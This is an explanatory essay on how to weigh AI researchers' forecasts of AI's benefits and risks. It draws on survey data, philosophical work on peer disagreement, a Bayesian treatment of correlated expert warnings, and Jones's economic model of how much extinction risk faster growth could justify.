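The two kinds of disagreement may also be connected. The few safety researchers in Field's study were more confident than the others that existing methods can produce AGI, and much less confident that anyone could turn it off. If this pattern is common, the people who expect the most powerful AI also expect the worst odds of controlling it. They will be more concerned than other people, but their hopes could be higher or lower, depending on whether the extra power they expect outweighs their doubts about control.

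## How to use expert opinion when hopes and concerns overlap

A newspaper could accurately report the 2023 survey under the headline "Most AI researchers are optimistic" or "Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster". The first group made up 68% of respondents and the second 58%, with about a third in both. A researcher would count towards both headlines if they gave a 60% chance to good outcomes, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to mildly bad ones and 10% to extremely bad ones.

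The same survey could even support a misleading headline, "AI researchers blame fears on misunderstanding". Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify which concerns it meant, so a researcher may think that the public fears the wrong things and still give extinction a 10% chance.

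Journalists and researchers often ask experts for a single number, the probability of doom. Suppose Tara and Umar both answer 10%. Tara also sees a 60% chance of rapid growth in human flourishing, while Umar puts that chance at 2% and expects AI to change little unless it goes badly wrong. A reader who knows only the 10% can't tell that their views differ, and may not know which disasters the figure covers or by what date.

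A short and fair report of the survey would give the average probabilities for extremely good outcomes (23%) and extremely bad ones (9%), and add that about a third of respondents leaned towards good outcomes but still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance.

### When informed people disagree

Philosophers have studied what people should believe when an "epistemic peer", someone equally informed and capable, disagrees with them. Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that because everyone has limited evidence and sometimes misjudges it, a rational person must allow for her own mistakes. The paper concludes that we should often be much less confident when other competent people disagree with us.

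In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a more exact rule, the equal weight view. If you thought beforehand that a friend was as likely as you to judge a question correctly, you should still think so when you find that you disagree. He imagines you and a friend watching a long series of horse races and often naming different winners. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, you would end up almost sure that you were the better judge, even if you never learned which horses won. Elga considers this absurd.

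The rule takes account of the circumstances. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates that each share is $28 while the other gets $280, the first can favour her own answer, because before doing the sum she would have expected an answer that looked absurd to her to be wrong.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence itself. Suppose one person gives a claim 80%, another gives it 20%, and their shared evidence supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, but Kelly thinks the person who read the evidence correctly should move less. He also imagines two people who give a claim 70% and 90% when their evidence supports only 30%. If they split the difference, they reach 80%, which is reasonable under the equal weight view even though both misread the evidence. Kelly instead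 proposes the total evidence view, under which people should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that others read it differently.

This dispute matters less to a reader who can't judge the technical arguments about AI. Kelly accepts that someone whose only relevant evidence is the opinions of a group of peers should give each opinion equal weight. His objection applies more to a reader who can assess more of the arguments herself.

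Giving both sides equal weight still doesn't settle what number to believe. At the end of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, which is half the concerned group's figure but more than 80 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 1.5%, which is about 13 times the sceptics' figure and a thirteenth of the concerned group's. Kelly's examples use the ordinary average, but Elga says his view does not always call for simple averaging.

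Elga does not expect his rule to make people abandon their political or moral views. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard her as a peer on abortion. If Ann sets all those questions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth by.

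The two groups in the adversarial collaboration were in a similar position. They disagreed about AI's goals, economic growth and society's response to danger, so each could discount the other's judgement. An outside reader can compare such groups on questions outside their dispute. The superforecasters and subject experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on short-term questions overall, though the experts predicted AI progress more accurately. That is some reason to listen to both, but forecasters who were accurate over three years may not be accurate about extinction.

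### Opinions that come in bundles

If someone expects only good from AI, or only harm, we may suspect they have adopted a camp's opinions. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi makes a similar argument about American politics in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020). Opinions on abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and carbon taxes tend to cluster into two camps, even though an answer to one question doesn't commit anyone to an answer to another. He cites a survey of 406 people in which a single factor, roughly the left-right scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in opinions on nine issues.

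If one camp is right about all nine questions, the other must be wrong about all nine, and ignorance alone would not explain this. Someone guessing the answers to nine yes-or-no questions would get them all wrong only once in 512 attempts, on average. Joshi calls people who consistently choose wrong answers "anti-reliable". He finds it more plausible that neither camp is right about everything and that people hold their camp's views for reasons unrelated to truth. Loyal partisans should therefore be less confident in their views, especially if those views cluster tightly and cover many unrelated questions.

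The argument is no longer convincing if one belief explains all the answers. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get many calculations about a landing wrong, and that one error explains them all. Greta and Hugo's one disagreement, about whether engineers can control powerful AI, likewise explains why she is more hopeful and he is more concerned, so opposed hopes and concerns are not suspicious in themselves. Two questions are also very few for an argument like Joshi's, since someone who guesses will get both wrong a quarter of the time.

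His suspicion fits better when opinions line up on questions with no such connection. Knowing how far away AGI is does little to help us judge whether people could turn it off. Yet the few safety researchers in Field's survey were much less inclined than academics to think that AGI is distant or that it would be easy to turn off. They may have adopted their camp's opinions. But people who think AGI is distant or easy to turn off also have less reason to choose a career in AI safety, which could produce the same pattern without anyone reasoning badly.

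Expecting AI to be powerful can also give people a common reason for both high hopes and grave concerns. This clears them of Joshi's charge, but it means that a single mistake could undermine both expectations, as with the engineer. A reader who thinks powerful AI is half as likely as Emma does should halve both of her forecasts. It would be inconsistent to dismiss only her fears or only her hopes on these grounds.

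### Ten experts who share a premise

The agreement of many experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views fairly independently. Elga notes that the weight of many peers' opinions depends on this. Kelly makes the same assumption in his example of a mathematician whose colleagues all reject her proof. She approaches each of them separately and makes sure they don't influence one another.

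A calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that powerful AI would be hard to control. An expert has a 56% chance of issuing a warning if this danger is real and a 28% chance if it is not. Because a warning is twice as likely if the danger is real, hearing one doubles the odds of danger from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the reader's probability from 10% to 18%.

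If ten experts reach their views independently and all warn, the odds double ten times. This multiplies them by 1,024 and raises the reader's probability to 99%.

At the other extreme, all ten could be basing their views on one well-known argument, which they accept or reject together. If the argument has a 56% chance of persuading them when the danger is real and a 28% chance when it isn't, the reader learns as much from one warning as from ten, and her probability that the danger is real stays at 18% after the first.

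Most experts probably fall between these cases, taking some premises from a common source and then thinking for themselves. Suppose the ten have a 70% chance of accepting a shared premise if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, and that none of them gives a warning without it. Once they accept it, each decides separately, with an 80% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it isn't. A single warning still doubles the odds, because 70% of 80% is 56% and 40% of 70% is 28%. But ten warnings multiply the odds by only

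(70/40) × (80/70)¹⁰ ≈ 6.7

| How the ten experts reached their view | Ten warnings multiply the odds by | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,024 | 99% |
| From a shared premise, then separately | 6.7 | 42% |
| By repeating one argument | 2 | 18% |

Three independent warnings would multiply the odds by eight, so the ten experts who share a premise provide less evidence than three independent experts would. After hearing those ten, the reader would learn about as much from one independent expert as from five more who share the premise.

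Warnings from several experts are weaker evidence if they all rest on the same premise, such as that gaining power helps with nearly every goal, or that AI will soon be able to transform the world. The same is true of reassurance, since ten sceptics who all rely on society's ability to respond to early harm may share a mistake. It is also true of hopes, if they rest on a common belief that AI will make scientific talent plentiful.

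Kelly argues that as more peers reach their views independently, their opinions eventually outweigh the original evidence. If AI researchers rely on a few common premises, their opinions are less independent, and it takes many more of them to outweigh the evidence. Readers may therefore still have good reason to examine the arguments themselves, even after a survey of 2,778 people.

### Warnings from people with high hopes

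A warning about AI can seem more credible when it comes from someone with high hopes for the technology, such as Hinton, Bengio or Amodei. Suppose an opponent of AI has a 90% chance of predicting disaster if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't. Her warning should multiply a reader's estimate of the odds of danger by only 1.125, because she would probably have given it even if the danger weren't real. An enthusiast might have a 30% chance of giving the same warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, so his warning should triple those odds.

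When an expert with high hopes for AI also warns about it, those hopes are good evidence that the warning doesn't come from dislike of AI. An expert who relied only on a favourable feeling about AI would probably see little risk.

An enthusiast's hopes don't protect him from overestimating what AI can do, and enthusiasts may be especially prone to this mistake. If this mistake gave him a 20% chance of warning when there was no danger, his warning would multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5. A reader who doubts that AI will become powerful therefore has little reason to trust him more than a worried opponent.

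Experts with high hopes for AI can still have some selfish motives. Company heads may gain from making AI sound powerful, and a dramatic warning can bring attention even to academics with nothing to sell.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance from people who dislike AI. If someone opposes the AI companies and still considers extinction very unlikely, fondness for the technology can't be the reason. But she may want the public to focus on present harms, or she may underestimate AI because she has a low opinion of the people who build it. Agreement is most useful to a reader when it comes from people who are likely to make different mistakes, such as an enthusiast and an opponent who give the same warning for different reasons.

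### How much risk the benefits could justify

Forecasts alone don't settle what to do about AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He thinks AI is most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same circumstances where it could greatly raise living standards, as the argument from capability implies.

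In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use, but each year also brings a small chance of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

The value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by a typical estimate, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the value is about 6 years.

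If AI brings growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, society should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. If the risk is 2%, the limit is 5 years of consumption. Americans have already passed that limit, so they should not start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The time it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Economists measure this with a number called gamma (γ). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With a higher γ, people who grow richer soon benefit little from more money, but they could still lose their lives.

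Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's American average. If γ is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. It reaches 10 after 40 years of growth, when *c* is about 55. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33%. If γ is 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57.

| γ | Consumption grows to | Years of use | Total risk accepted |
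|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

In a richer model, Jones assumes the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. He calculates the highest risk worth taking for that growth, and for two scenarios with larger benefits. In one, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. In the other, AI makes everyone infinitely rich immediately but does not lengthen their lives.

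| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can benefit a person only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk if γ is 2 or 3. Longer lives justify much more risk because they give people more years of life, which is what extinction would take from them. The risk someone would accept can therefore depend as much on what she hopes for as on how likely she thinks it is.

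With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction on these grounds. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and adopting that view would lower the acceptable risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

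### The same forecast and different policies

Jones's limits assume that AI will succeed unless it kills everyone, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave the middle three outcomes 68% on average. Suppose Vera and Walter both accept the survey's averages of 23% for the extremely good outcome and 9% for the extremely bad one. They take these to mean Jones's faster growth and human extinction, and they assume that otherwise life will go on as it would have without AI. The highest risk each should accept is then

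chance of success × limit / (1 − limit)

where "limit" is the figure from Jones's table. Vera's γ is 1.01, so her highest acceptable risk is 0.23 × 0.35 / 0.65, or about 12%. Walter's γ is 2, so his is 0.23 × 0.049 / 0.951, or about 1.2%. Both expect a 9% risk, but Vera would go ahead and Walter would refuse, although they agree on every probability.

If they also expected success to bring longer lives, Walter's limit would rise to 9.4% and he would narrowly accept. The chance of disaster would still be 9%, and he would still give 9% as his probability of doom.

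People can also disagree because some are richer than others. In Jones's simple model with γ at 2, the average American values a year of life at 6 years of her own consumption, while a person with half the average American's consumption values it at 2.5. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, using it is worthwhile only for people who value a year of life at less than 5 years of their consumption, so the poorer person would want to use AI for a while and the average American would not.

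Many decisions are about speed. If a delay would make AI safer, a person with very high hopes may favour it, since most of the benefits would still be available afterwards. But anyone who hopes for cures also has a reason to oppose delay, because people will die waiting for them. Two people could agree about how much safer a five-year delay would make AI and how many people would die in the meantime, and still disagree about whether to delay.

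### What researchers said they wanted

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster progress. Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about a rival getting ahead. A researcher who chose "somewhat slower" might therefore still oppose a pause by one company or country.

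We can't infer researchers' hopes and concerns from their answers about how fast AI should progress. One person may want faster progress because she expects cures, and another because he sees little danger. Someone with both high hopes and dire concerns could choose any of the five speeds, depending on how she weighs the outcomes and what she thinks a delay would achieve.

Researchers agreed much more about safety research. Of the 1,329 who answered a question about it, 70% wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Only 35% preferred slower AI progress. If both sets of answers represent the same population, at least half of those who want more safety research do not want AI to slow down. Such research could appeal to both Vera and Walter, because it might reduce the risk without giving up the benefits.

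Respondents who supported more safety research did not necessarily think it should come before other work. Grace and colleagues also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. This was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field according to 54% of respondents, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on those other problems.
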